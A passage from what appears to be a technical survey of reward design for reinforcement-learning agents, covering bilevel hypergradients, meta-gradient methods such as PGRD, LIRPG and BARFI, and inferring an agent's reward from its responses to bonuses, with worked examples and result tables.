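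Wei and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point, and they show with a small example how little this can settle. One agent will change its behaviour for a payment of 1, and the other for a payment of 2. The designer gains 5 if either of them changes and 6 if both do. There are four stationary points:

| Payment to agent 1 | Payment to agent 2 | Designer's net return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
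| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

The designer should reward only the first agent, but an algorithm that stops at any of the four points still satisfies the theorem's guarantee.

In Wei and colleagues' main experiment, two robots move around a six-by-six grid and sometimes slip at random. Each robot receives a reward of 10 at its main goal, 8 at either of two lesser goals and −5 in a fire. The designer wants both robots to end up at lesser goals and can offer each a bonus for reaching one particular lesser goal. The researchers ran the algorithm three times, always with initial bonuses of 2 but with different initial policies.

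| Initial policies | Final payments | Designer's return before costs | Designer's net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Policies that are best for the designer | 3.23 and 4.36 | 9.70 | 8.94 |
| Robot 1 likely to reach a lesser goal, robot 2 unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

All three runs converged and satisfied the constraint almost exactly. Starting from what the robots would do gave a result close to zero, while starting from the behavior the designer wanted gave 8.94. A designer should therefore try several starting points, including policies that the agents would not yet choose.

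The convergence proof also rests on a disputed step. Wei and colleagues state as a corollary that the agents' returns satisfy the PL condition with one constant for all policies and payments. Yang and colleagues say that researchers have proved only a non-uniform version, in which the constant can vary. Shen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a uniform version holds for bilevel algorithms. If the constant can shrink towards zero during the search, the proof does not guarantee the stated rate of convergence.

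## Gradients through an agent that is still learning or planning

The hypergradient measures how an agent's best response changes with the reward, but many agents never reach a best response. A learning agent may run out of time, and a planning agent may look only a few steps ahead. The reward then also matters because it affects what the agent learns first and how fast. For this reason, the best reward in Sorg's fishing experiment changed with the agent's lifespan.

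A meta-gradient is the derivative of the designer's return through the agent's actual learning or planning steps. To compute it, the designer has to know how the agent learns or plans, which usually means having built the agent. Researchers have mostly applied meta-gradients to agents with no competing interests and to bonuses that don't count against the designer's return. In that case, a reward other than the designer's own reward G can work better only by making up for the agent's limits.

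### An agent that plans a few steps ahead

Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, presented what they believed to be the first algorithm that improves a reward function during a single agent's life. They called it Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD). The agent has a transition model P, and before each action it plans d steps ahead from its current state. Its only reward is the bonus b, which depends on parameters θ. Its Q-values are

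Q₀(s, a) = b(s, a),

Q_d(s, a) = b(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over a′. The agent then picks an action from the softmax of Q_d at temperature τ. The designer can calculate the effect of θ on the agent's behaviour in two steps:

∂Q_d(s, a) = ∂b(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ∂Q_{d−1}(s′, a*),

∂π(a | s) = π(a | s) [∂Q_d(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q_d(s, a′)] / τ.

Here a* is the action with the highest value of Q_{d−1} in state s′, and ∂Q₀ is ∂b. The second formula is the softmax derivative from the previous section. The first differs from the one in that section because the sum stops after d steps, so a bonus beyond the planning depth has a derivative of zero. The calculation has the same form as planning, and the agent can do both at once.

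After each action, PGRD makes two updates:

z ← βz + ∂π(a | s)/π(a | s),

θ ← θ + α(gz − λθ).

Here g is the designer's latest reward, α is a step size, and β is between 0 and 1. The vector z is a fading record of how each parameter affected the probability of the agent's recent actions. If the designer receives a reward soon afterward, PGRD raises the parameters that made those actions more likely. The term λθ keeps the parameters from growing without limit.

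With a planning depth of zero, the agent compares only the bonuses for its immediate actions, so the bonus acts as a score for each action. PGRD then reduces to OLPOMDP, an ordinary policy gradient algorithm. Sorg and colleagues therefore treat the reward as a way to parameterize a policy, with a planner that turns the parameters into behaviour.

The main experiment uses a three-by-three grid with a dead-end corridor in each row. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. Moves fail a tenth of the time, and the agent learns its transition model as it goes. The worm is never more than six steps away, so planning six steps ahead is effectively planning without a depth limit. An agent that did so gained nothing from PGRD, as expected. At every smaller planning depth,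 an agent whose reward PGRD adjusted ate more worms than one that kept the designer's reward.

The form of the reward also mattered. With a separate parameter for every combination of observation and action, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible return. A more compact reward had parameters for the designer's reward and for how long ago the agent had last visited a place or tried an action there. Agents that planned at least three steps ahead learned faster with the compact reward because it led them to keep exploring, but agents that planned fewer steps never reached the best return with it. These results are averages over 130 runs, with α and β tuned for each depth.

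In a second environment, the agent swings a two-link robot arm by applying torque at the elbow, and the designer receives a reward of 1 whenever the tip rises high enough. The agent has a perfect model, but the environment is continuous and the agent can't plan far enough ahead to find the best action. PGRD with six steps of planning did better than the same planner with a fixed reward, and better than PGRD without planning. Sorg and colleagues also improved the rewards of agents that planned with incorrect models.

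They prove that PGRD converges if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, λ is positive and the agent's model is fixed. The proof also assumes that every reward leads to a single long-run distribution over states. The limit is typically a local optimum, but only an approximate one, because z discounts the past and λ pulls the parameters toward zero. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because they used a constant step size and set λ to zero.

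### One learning step

A planner recomputes its behaviour from the reward before every action. A learning agent instead stores its behaviour in policy parameters y, and the reward affects it only by changing those parameters. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, differentiate through one such change. Their agent learns from the sum of the designer's reward and a bonus, which they call the extrinsic and the intrinsic reward. One update is

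y′ = y + α ∇V(y, G + b),

where V(y, r) is short for V(π, r) when the policy π has parameters y. The designer wants V(y′, G) to be as high as possible. By the chain rule,

dV(y′, G)/dθ = ∇V(y′, G) · dy′/dθ.

The old parameters y and the reward G don't depend on θ, so only the bonus contributes to the second factor. For a recorded sequence of states and actions, it is

dy′/dθ = α Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) [∂b(sₜ, aₜ) + γ ∂b(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + …],

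with the outer sum over time steps t. The vector ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which y must move to make action a more likely, so a larger bonus pushes the policy toward the actions that came before it.

Suppose raising a bonus by 1 would change two policy parameters by 0.02 and −0.01. If the designer's return rises by 5 per unit of the first parameter and by 4 per unit of the second, the meta-gradient is 0.02 × 5 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.06, so the designer raises the bonus. The bonus affects the designer's return only by changing the policy.

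The factor ∇V(y′, G) is evaluated at the updated policy, so estimating it would normally take new data. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old data, giving more weight to actions that the updated policy takes more often than the old policy did, a method called importance sampling. Each round therefore needs no more data than ordinary learning.

They tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games by adding it to A2C, a standard policy gradient algorithm. After 50 million steps per run, A2C with LIRPG scored higher than A2C alone in all 15 games. In nine of them, the margin was more than 10% on a scale based on human scores. But they tried 24 combinations of settings for the bonus in each game and reported the best, while A2C kept its default settings, so some of the advantage may come from this search. Giving the agent a constant bonus for every step it survives beat LIRPG in two games.

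A second experiment, with simulated robots that learn to move, avoids this problem by using the same settings for all five robots. The robots received the designer's reward only once every 20 steps, but the bonus at every step. LIRPG did better than the standard algorithm PPO for four robots and worse for the fifth, a four-legged "ant". Zheng and colleagues also trained agents on the learned bonus alone. Three of the five did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better, so the bonus evidently contained most of the information about the task.

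### A bonus that helps now and hurts later

LIRPG takes the agent's current parameters as given and optimizes the reward only for its effect on the policy after one update. It can therefore produce a bonus that improves the next policy but slows later learning.

Suppose an agent can sell a damaged part for 4 or repair it. The right repair method makes the part worth 10, and the wrong one makes it worthless. The agent repairs with probability p and, when it repairs, uses the right method with probability q. The designer's return is 4(1 − p) + 10pq. The designer gives the agent this reward plus a bonus x for selling, which costs the designer nothing. At each update, the agent changes p and q by 0.04 times the corresponding derivatives of its own return:

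p′ = p + 0.04(10q − 4 − x),

q′ = q + 0.4p,

except that neither can leave the range from 0 to 1. The agent learns about repair methods only by repairing, so q grows more slowly when p is small.

An agent that had finished learning would repair the part with the right method for any bonus below 6, so the hypergradient is zero. But the bonus makes a large difference for an agent that starts with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. The table shows the designer's return after different numbers of updates. The last column shows the return with a bonus of 3 for repairing, which is the same as x = −3.

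| Updates | No bonus | Bonus of 3 for selling | Bonus of 3 for repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3.62 | 3.74 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 4.18 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 6.46 |
| 5 | 6.88 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| 7 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

After one update, the agent repairs well only 30% of the time, so an attempted repair is worth 3 on average, while selling is worth 4. The bonus for selling therefore helps at first. Increasing x from zero raises the designer's return after one update by 0.04 per unit, but lowers the return after two updates by 0.096 per unit. About 0.042 of this loss arises because the agent repairs less often when repairs have become worthwhile, and the other 0.054 because it has had less practice.

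A designer that differentiates through one update at a time would get a derivative of −0.021 at the second update and begin to lower the bonus. This derivative captures only part of the problem. It omits the loss of practice because it takes the agent's current skill as given. With less initial skill, the agent would need more updates before repairs became worthwhile, and the designer would keep raising the bonus until then. With a constant bonus of 3, the agent stops repairing at the third update and never starts again.

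### Carrying the derivative through earlier updates

A longer derivative includes the effect of the reward on the parameters that the agent brings to each update. Stadie, Zhang and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, write out the full derivative and show which parts the one-step method leaves out. Let D be the derivative of the agent's parameters with respect to θ before an update, and D′ the same derivative after it. Then

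D′ = (I + αH)D + αM,

where H and M contain the second derivatives of the agent's return, as in implicit differentiation. The one-step method sets D to zero before every update, which leaves only αM.

In the repair example, the derivatives of p and q with respect to the bonus are −0.04 and 0 after the first update, and −0.08 and −0.016 after the second. The −0.016 is the effect of lost practice, which disappears if D is reset to zero between updates.

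If the agent keeps learning until its parameters settle, D settles too. Setting D′ = D gives HD = −M, or D = −H⁻¹M, which is the formula for an agent that has finished optimizing. The same calculation therefore gives the one-step derivative after one update and the hypergradient once the parameters have settled.

Storing the matrix D takes a lot of memory. With 10,000 policy parameters and 10,000 reward parameters, it has 100 million entries. Stadie and colleagues avoid it by training a function that predicts the agent's policy parameters from the reward parameters. They can then differentiate this function without going back through the agent's updates. During training, they add random noise to the reward parameters so that the function learns how the policy should respond to nearby rewards.

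This replaces truncation with a different approximation. The derivative is accurate only if the function lets the reward affect the whole policy, but Stadie and colleagues connect the reward only to the scaling and shifting of the policy network's last layer. On simulated robots, averaged over five runs, the method ended with higher returns than LIRPG and PPO across the tasks they considered. In several tasks it trailed for the first half of training, possibly because the function was still inaccurate.

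### Using a hint of unknown quality

Designers often already have an idea of what might help the agent, such as a reward for moving toward the goal. Adding such a shaping reward can speed up learning, but it can also lead the agent to pursue the hint instead of the goal. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the designer learn how much weight to give it. If f is the shaping reward, the agent's total reward is

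G(s, a) + w(s, a) f(s, a),

and the designer adjusts the weights w to raise its own return. A negative weight turns a penalty into a reward.

Hu and colleagues approximate the derivative in three ways. The first makes the weights an input to the policy, so the designer can directly compute how the agent's actions depend on them. The second differentiates through the latest update, as LIRPG does. The third uses the recursion for D to carry the derivative over from earlier rounds.

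They tested all three methods on a simulated cart that must balance a pole for up to 200 steps. When the shaping reward favoured pushes that straightened the pole, every method helped. In one version of the task, PPO alone balanced the pole for about 170 steps, and for nearly 200 with shaping. The average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 with the one-step derivative and to 1.8 with the longer one.

Hu and colleagues then reversed the hint, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it straightened the pole. An agent that added the hint directly to its reward did badly throughout. With continuous actions, the first method reached about 130 steps, and both meta-gradient methods reached about 180 by learning negative weights. Carrying the derivative further brought no clear benefit in this test. They then gave the learned weights to new agents, which learned faster and reached better policies than agents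 trained by PPO alone.

These tests were easier than they look because the hint was always good or always bad. A single learned weight for all states did better than any of the three methods. When Hu and colleagues made the hint helpful on one side of the balance point and harmful on the other, the single weight fell behind.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, work on the same problem but wait for the agent's learning algorithm to converge, then use implicit differentiation at the point it reaches. Unlike the methods of the previous section, theirs doesn't assume this point is a best response. Many popular policy gradient algorithms leave out a discount factor and so follow a slightly wrong gradient. Gupta and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible reward, together with an adjusted discount factor for the agent, can correct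 this error.

For each state, BARFI learns a weight for the designer's reward, a weight for the hint, and an extra reward for each action. It also learns the agent's discount factor and penalizes high values, which favours rewards that show the agent right away whether an action was good.

The table compares BARFI with two simpler ways of using a hint. In CartPole, the hint rewards the agent for imitating either a good policy or a bad one. In MountainCar, where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, the hint rewards either a good driving strategy or speed alone. Higher scores are better.

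| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adding the hint | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Using BARFI lowers performance a little when the hint is good and prevents severe failure when it is bad. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Its strange results here come from a variant whose potential also depends on the action, so that guarantee doesn't apply. If each correct action has a potential of 1 and γ is 0.99, two correct actions in a row earn 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The good hint therefore slightly penalizes correct actions, and the bad hint can reward them.

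In a grid world, Gupta and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and a misleading reward of 50 each time it entered the central square. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards can circle the centre forever. BARFI learned to penalize entering the central square.

### Rewards for a whole lifetime

LIRPG adjusts the bonus while one agent learns one task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead look for a reward function that can train many agents from scratch. Each agent starts with a random policy, faces a task drawn at random, and learns over hundreds of episodes, which together make up its lifetime. The designer's objective is the total reward G over that lifetime, so an episode that earns nothing can still be worthwhile if the agent learns something that helps in later episodes.

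The reward function is a recurrent neural network that takes the agent's whole history as input. It can therefore reward a visit to a place the agent has never seen and stop rewarding visits there later. The agent learns only from these rewards, and only the reward function passes from one lifetime to the next.

A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues cut the derivative off after a fixed number of updates and train a second network to predict how much of G the agent will collect in the rest of its lifetime. In the repair example, such a prediction could give credit for practice, because an agent that has repaired more parts will earn more later. But the prediction would have to be accurate, and the derivative would still omit the effect of the current reward on updates beyond the cut-off.

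They tested the method in four small grid worlds:

- In the first, a hidden goal stays in the same place for the agent's 200 episodes. The learned reward led the agent to unexplored squares until it found the goal, and then back to the goal every time.
- In the second, the agent can collect one of three objects of unknown value. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The agent learned to try A and C once each, keep to the better one, and avoid B.
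- The third adds a key that the agent must fetch before it can open a box. Agents that learned from G never opened any box, while the learned reward brought new agents close to the best possible exploration.
- In the fourth, the values of A and C swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent's current favourite, which made its policy more random and helped it to switch.

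Removing the history from the network's input hurt performance badly. Replacing the lifetime return with the return of a single episode also hurt performance in the last three worlds, where the agent must give up reward in one episode to learn something for the next.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the reward learned in the world with three objects to new kinds of agents. Some had their controls reversed, so that "left" moved them right and "up" moved them down. Others could also move diagonally. A third group used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, although the designer had developed the reward with agents that used a policy gradient algorithm. The reward helped all three groups learn.

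Two methods that transfer a trained policy did poorly when the controls were reversed, because the policy still chose the old actions. One of them, RL², had outperformed the learned reward before the change. A transferred policy is better when nothing changes, because a new agent given a learned reward must first learn how to move. The learned reward still worked after the reversal because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action it took.

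These tests changed what the agent's actions did, but not the map or the kinds of objects on it. Adding a shortcut, for example, would be a different kind of test because it could change which places are worth visiting.

### Rewards chosen for the learner's current policy

Meta-gradient methods adjust the reward in small steps while the agent learns. A designer who already knows the best policy can instead choose a new reward for each stage of learning. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), describes an expert who knows the best policy and its value function and wants the agent to reach that policy quickly.

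In the basic version, the expert designs the reward once, without considering what the agent can already do. The reward has to be informative, easy to interpret and consistent with the original task, so that an agent that maximizes it also does the task the original reward defined.

In the adaptive version, ExpAdaRD, the expert observes the agent's current policy, chooses the reward most informative for an agent with that policy, lets the agent learn from it, and repeats. Agents that start with different policies can therefore get different rewards for the same task, and an agent's reward can change over time. The reward must also have a simple structure, such as one based on groups of states or a small decision tree.

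The repair example shows why this can help. A bonus for repairing is most useful while the agent uses the right method less than 40% of the time, because below that rate repairs are worth less than selling and the agent learns to avoid them. Above it, the agent has a reason to repair without any bonus. An expert who knows the right method can predict that repairing will become worthwhile, while a one-step meta-gradient initially points in the wrong direction.

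Devidze tested the adaptive method in a grid world with several rooms and in a task where the agent must pick up a key before going to a goal. Both tests included groups of learners with different initial policies. The method needs an expert who has already solved the task, so it suits teaching a known solution better than discovering a new one. In another chapter of the thesis, the agent has no expert and instead learns its own reward online, with an added bonus for exploration.

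### Cost, noise and guarantees

To differentiate through many updates, a computer normally has to store the agent's state at each one. For a policy with a million parameters, 1,000 updates require storing at least a billion numbers, not counting the data used in each update. Gupta and colleagues built a version of BARFI that stores all these states, but they advise against using it because its time and memory grew with the number of updates. The time and memory their standard version needs are proportional to the number of parameters, but it assumes that the agent converges and that its Hessian is invertible.

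Derivatives through more updates can also be noisier. The recursion for D multiplies the earlier derivative by I + αH at every update. If this factor stretches some direction by 10% each time, an error in that direction is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 updates. If the factor shrinks the direction by 10%, less than 0.003% of the original effect remains, and the designer can no longer tell what effect its early rewards had. Even a one-step derivative is noisy, because it is the product of two estimates from random samples. Importance sampling adds more noise when the old and new policies differ. Truncation reduces the noise but introduces the bias shown in the repair example.

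A designer can avoid differentiating through the agent's updates. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), a "proposer" model writes a reward function as a short program, such as an arithmetic formula built from given components. The designer trains an agent with this reward and scores the agent on separate validation tasks. The proposer then learns from these scores by reinforcement learning. Since the score reflects the whole training run, the designer doesn't have to truncate a derivative. But the designer has to train an agent to score each proposal, and can't tell from the score which part of the reward was responsible for the result.

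None of these methods guarantees that the agent will end up with the policy that is best for the designer. PGRD is proven to converge, but only to something like a local optimum. Zheng, Oh and Singh derive the one-step update without proving that it converges. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that no theorem shows that the shaping weights learned by Hu and colleagues' method preserve the optimal policy. The reward may also keep changing as long as the agent learns, so the final version suits an agent that has already trained on the earlier ones. A new agent trained only on the final version may learn something else. Hu and colleagues' test with new agents and the lifetime experiments are reassuring on this point, but only for the small tasks they used.

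Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but Gupta and colleagues prove that it leaves the average update of a basic policy gradient algorithm unchanged and can make the updates noisier. They also recount that, for Q-learning, it is equivalent to starting from different Q-values. A designer who wants to change how a policy gradient agent learns therefore has to use rewards that could also change the policy it learns, and check that policy against G.

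## Inferring the agent's own reward from its responses

Meta-gradients suit a designer that has built the agent and knows what rewards it receives. A parent or a retailer doesn't know the agent's own reward R. Without R, the designer can't calculate the agent's best response to a bonus, even when both have the same transition model, but it can offer a bonus and observe what the agent does.

Zhang and Parkes consider it impractical to ask the agent for its reward directly. People find it hard to assign a number to a single state when states depend on one another, and they have never considered most of the policies available to them. A designer that can't dictate the agent's actions also can't make it answer questions.

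Watching the agent without offering it anything doesn't tell the designer how large a bonus has to be. By Ng and Russell's inequalities, a policy that is optimal for some reward is also optimal for every positive multiple of it. In the inspection example, an agent that skips the inspection may dislike it slightly or intensely. Zhang and Parkes mention a car buyer, for whom a five-dollar discount would be too small to matter.

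### Testing a guess

The method of Zhang and Parkes, active indirect elicitation, tests guesses about R by offering bonuses based on them. It has five steps:

1. Observe the agent's policy without a bonus, and write down the inequalities that R must satisfy for this policy to be optimal.
2. Find a reward R̂ that satisfies all the inequalities so far, and an admissible bonus b̂ that would lead an agent with reward R̂ to a policy worth at least κ more to the designer than the best one yet observed. The intended actions must beat all others by the strictness margin ε.
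3. Offer b̂ and observe the agent's new policy π′.
4. Add the inequalities that make π′ optimal for R + b̂. If π′ is the best policy so far for the designer, record b̂.
5. Go back to step 2. If no suitable pair of R̂ and b̂ exists, stop and use the recorded bonus.

Step 2 is the mixed-integer program for a known reward, with R̂ as an extra variable. After choosing R̂, the designer can solve the original program to find the bonus that would be best if R̂ were the agent's true reward.

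If the designer has a target policy, it only needs to solve linear programs and can stop as soon as the agent adopts the target. Suppose the designer in the inspection example wants the agent to inspect and knows only that inspecting costs the agent between 0 and 2. When offered x, an agent with cost c inspects if 0.4x is greater than c. If the designer guesses that the cost is 1 and offers 2.5, an agent with that cost is indifferent and may skip. The designer then learns only that c is at least 1, which is consistent with its guess, so it could repeat the same offer forever. Adding a margin of 0.01 to the guessed cost raises the offer to 2.525. If the agent skips at that offer, its cost must be at least 1.01, which rules out the guess.

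The number of offers depends on how the designer guesses. If the designer always guesses the lowest remaining cost, each refusal rules out an interval of only 0.01, and the search may take 200 offers. Guessing the middle of the remaining range takes at most seven, but the designer can end up paying more than necessary. An agent with a cost of 0.2 would accept the first offer, 2.525, although 0.5 would have been enough. Zhang and Parkes allow this in the workshop version of the method, because they drop the goal of minimizing the payment when the reward is unknown and look for any admissible bonus that works.

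### Why the search ends

In a larger MDP, R has one entry per state, and infinitely many rewards may fit the agent's behaviour, so a method that removed them one at a time would never finish. Zhang and Parkes use the margin to prove that each wrong prediction removes a whole region of rewards.

Suppose the true reward differed from R̂ by less than δ in every state. The value of the predicted policy would then differ by less than δ/(1 − γ) from any starting point. The immediate reward is the same for all actions in a state, so the gap between two Q-values would change by less than 2γδ/(1 − γ). If

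δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ),

this change is smaller than ε, and the intended actions would still have been the best ones. The agent would have adopted the predicted policy. Since it didn't, the designer can discard every reward in a cube with sides of 2δ around R̂. The rewards are bounded, so a finite number of such cubes covers them all.

If the agent behaves as predicted, the guess may still be wrong, because agents with different rewards can respond to a bonus in the same way. But the designer's best return has risen by at least κ, and the predicted return under the next guess must be at least κ higher still. The return can rise by this much only a finite number of times, because it cannot exceed the return from the designer's optimal policy.

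When the search ends, the designer's return is within κ of the best it could achieve with a margin of ε. A smaller margin makes this guarantee stronger but also shrinks the cubes. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.7, the values in Zhang and Parkes's experiments, δ is about 0.002. If rewards are at most 1 and there are 16 states, the number of cubes in the bound is (1/δ)¹⁶, or more than 10⁴², so the proof that the search ends doesn't show that it will end in a practical amount of time.

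### Conditions for a fast search

For a fixed target policy, the designer can do much better by guessing the centroid (the centre of mass) of the remaining rewards. These form a convex set, because all the constraints are linear. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Each failed offer therefore removes at least 37% of what remains. Zhang and Parkes derive a limit of

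|S| log(R_max/δ) / log(1/(1 − 1/e))

rounds, where R_max is the largest possible reward. In the case above, this is about 214 rounds, compared with 10⁴².

Computing the centroid exactly is intractable for large problems, but averaging random samples works almost as well if the number of samples is proportional to |S|. The logarithmic bound then holds with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The sampling takes time proportional to |S|⁶, so 100 states would require on the order of a trillion operations per round. Zhang and Parkes doubt that this would scale well.

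In their general framework for environment design, Zhang and colleagues (2009) give conditions under which a logarithmic bound holds for other goals. The parameters that remain possible must form a convex set in every round, and the designer must guess the centroid of that set. After each refuted guess, the designer must be able to compute a flat boundary between the remaining parameters and a small cube around that guess. The set of allowed parameters must also include a small cube around the true parameters.

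The designer then searches for the highest achievable return by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For each candidate return, it makes a limited number of offers and gives up on that candidate if none succeeds. The number of rounds is at most the number of halvings times the limit on offers per candidate, and both grow only logarithmically with the required precision. These conditions hold, for example, if the agent solves a linear program with unknown costs and the designer wants one particular decision.

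They can fail in value-based policy teaching. The rewards under which the designer can induce a given policy form a convex set, but the union of these sets across policies may not be convex, and the centroid could lie in a gap between them. For this problem, Zhang and colleagues claim only a bound proportional to the number of cubes.

### Rounds in practice

Zhang and Parkes therefore use a heuristic, two-sided slack maximization. The designer chooses a guess that satisfies all the inequalities by as wide a margin, or slack, as possible, which keeps it away from the edges of the remaining set. Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies the slack by ten, so a penalty on large rewards keeps the designer from choosing a huge guess just to increase the slack. The designer then computes the highest return it could get if the guess were right. Among the bonuses that achieve this return, it offers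 the one with the most slack, so that a failed prediction rules out a large region around the guess.

They tested the heuristic on the simulated child walking home, with 6 to 16 states and 10 instances for each result. It averaged fewer than 7 rounds at every size, including the rounds needed to prove that no better bonus remained. A heuristic that chose the guess and bonus only for the highest possible return did poorly on small grids, but all four heuristics they tried averaged under 15 rounds on the larger ones. In the workshop paper's advertising network, a similar heuristic for a fixed target policy averaged around 10 rounds.

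These numbers are small compared with the theoretical bounds, but each round may take a long time because the agent has to settle on a new best policy and the designer has to observe what it does in every state. Zhang and colleagues later extended the method for fixed targets to partial observations.

### Agents that hold out for more

The agent must also keep the same reward throughout and respond honestly to each offer, without trying to influence later ones. Zhang and Parkes expect mild violations of these assumptions to do little harm.

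But an agent can gain a lot by holding out for a larger bonus. In the inspection example, the agent loses only 0.04 per part by refusing a bonus of 2.6. If the designer concludes that inspecting costs the agent more than 1 and raises the bonus to 5, the agent's return rises from 1.34 to 3.50. The designer's inequalities would then exclude the agent's true reward.

Zhang and colleagues consider a designer that cares only about getting the target decision, and an agent that prefers any change the designer might make to no change. The agent may refuse some offers, but if it is sufficiently patient, it eventually makes the desired decision because it doesn't want the designer to give up. The result doesn't guarantee low payments for the designer. Zhang and Parkes left strategic agents as an open problem for value-based policy teaching.

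### The same behaviour from different rewards

An agent with a softmax policy reveals more about its reward, because the probabilities of its actions show how strongly it prefers one to another. But those probabilities are the same for R and for any version of it with potential-based shaping,

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential. If the designer only adds bonuses, it doesn't matter which of the two it has inferred. R + b and R′ + b also differ only by shaping, so agents with these rewards respond identically to every bonus.

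The difference matters if the designer changes the transition probabilities. The shaping term in R′ contains the old probabilities and no longer cancels under the new ones. In the hypergradient, the derivative of the agent's Q-function with respect to a parameter of the dynamics is

∂Q(s, a) = E[γ V(s₁) ∂log P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + γ² V(s₂) ∂log P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + …],

for an agent that starts in s and takes action a. As Kusaka and colleagues point out, an agent with reward R′ has the value function V − Φ. A designer that infers R′ therefore subtracts the same sum with Φ in place of V, and its hypergradient can be wrong by any amount. Only a constant potential is harmless, because the transition probabilities always sum to 1.

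The error can even reverse the sign. Suppose the agent in the inspection example has a temperature of 0.1 and cares about quality, valuing a clean part at 2.5. Inspecting still reduces its reward by 1, and the designer gives no bonus. The agent gains 0.4 × 2.5 − 1 = 0 by inspecting, so it inspects half the time, as would an agent with no preferences. A reward of zero is a shaped version of the true reward, and a designer that observes only this behaviour can't tell the two apart.

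Now suppose the designer can choose a material that changes the probability q that an uninspected part is clean.

| Value of q | Actual probability of inspecting | Designer's actual return | Return predicted with zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 8.62 | 6.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 6.23 | 7.50 |

A better material makes inspection less useful, so the agent, whose own reward favours clean parts, inspects less. At q = 0.5, the true hypergradient is −20 per unit of q, the sum of +5 from cleaner uninspected parts and −25 from the change in behaviour. With the inferred reward of zero, the second term is zero and the designer computes a hypergradient of +5. The designer would therefore raise q, which would reduce its return.

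### Combining responses under different dynamics

The designer can resolve this ambiguity by observing the agent with more than one material. Let v be the value of a clean part to the agent and c the cost of inspecting. The behaviour at q = 0.5 implies that 0.4v − c = 0. At q = 0.4, the agent inspects 92% of the time, so 0.5v − c = 0.25. The only solution is v = 2.5 and c = 1. The second material must change how much inspecting raises the probability of a clean part. If it lowered that probability by 0.1 whether or not the agent inspected, the agent would still inspect half the time and the designer would learn nothing new.

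The reward-estimated hypergradient (RE-HG) of Kusaka and colleagues uses the changes the designer makes anyway as it improves the environment. The agent has a new best response to each new setting, and the designer can infer something from it about the agent's reward, which stays the same.

Their theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = ω · φ(s, a). In the example, the features are whether the agent inspects and whether the part is clean, with weights −1 and 2.5. Let ψ(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of the features when the agent takes action a in state s. In each state, behaviour depends only on how ω · ψ differs between actions. The matrix C_k measures how much ψ varies between the agent's actions under setting k, averaged over the states it visits. If C_k maps a change in ω to zero, that change has no effect on behaviour in setting k, so the designer's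 inferred weights ω_k may be wrong by any such change.

The designer combines its estimates by solving

(C₁ + … + C_K) ω = C₁ω₁ + … + C_Kω_K.

Each C_kω_k equals C_k times the true weights, because C_k removes the error in ω_k. The true weights therefore solve the equation, and any other solution differs from them only by a change that doesn't affect behaviour in any setting. If the settings vary enough, the only such change is to add a constant to every reward, which doesn't affect the hypergradient. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that the error in the hypergradient is at most proportional to the remaining error in the weights.

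With a finite number of observations, changes that should have no effect appear to have a small one, so solving the equation involves dividing by numbers close to zero. An eigenvalue of 0.001, for example, turns an error of 0.01 into an error of 10. RE-HG therefore sets all eigenvalues of C_k below a threshold to 0 and all others to 1. This discards directions about which the data contain little information and makes the equation more stable. In the experiments, it also kept the estimated rewards from becoming very large, although Kusaka and colleagues don't claim a theoretical guarantee of this.

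The convergence result assumes that the settings are fixed in advance and that the estimates are independent, but in the actual algorithm each setting depends on earlier estimates. A second proof allows for this dependence, but it covers a version of the algorithm that computes the truncated matrix from earlier or separate data, which is not the version that was tested.

### What the experiments measured

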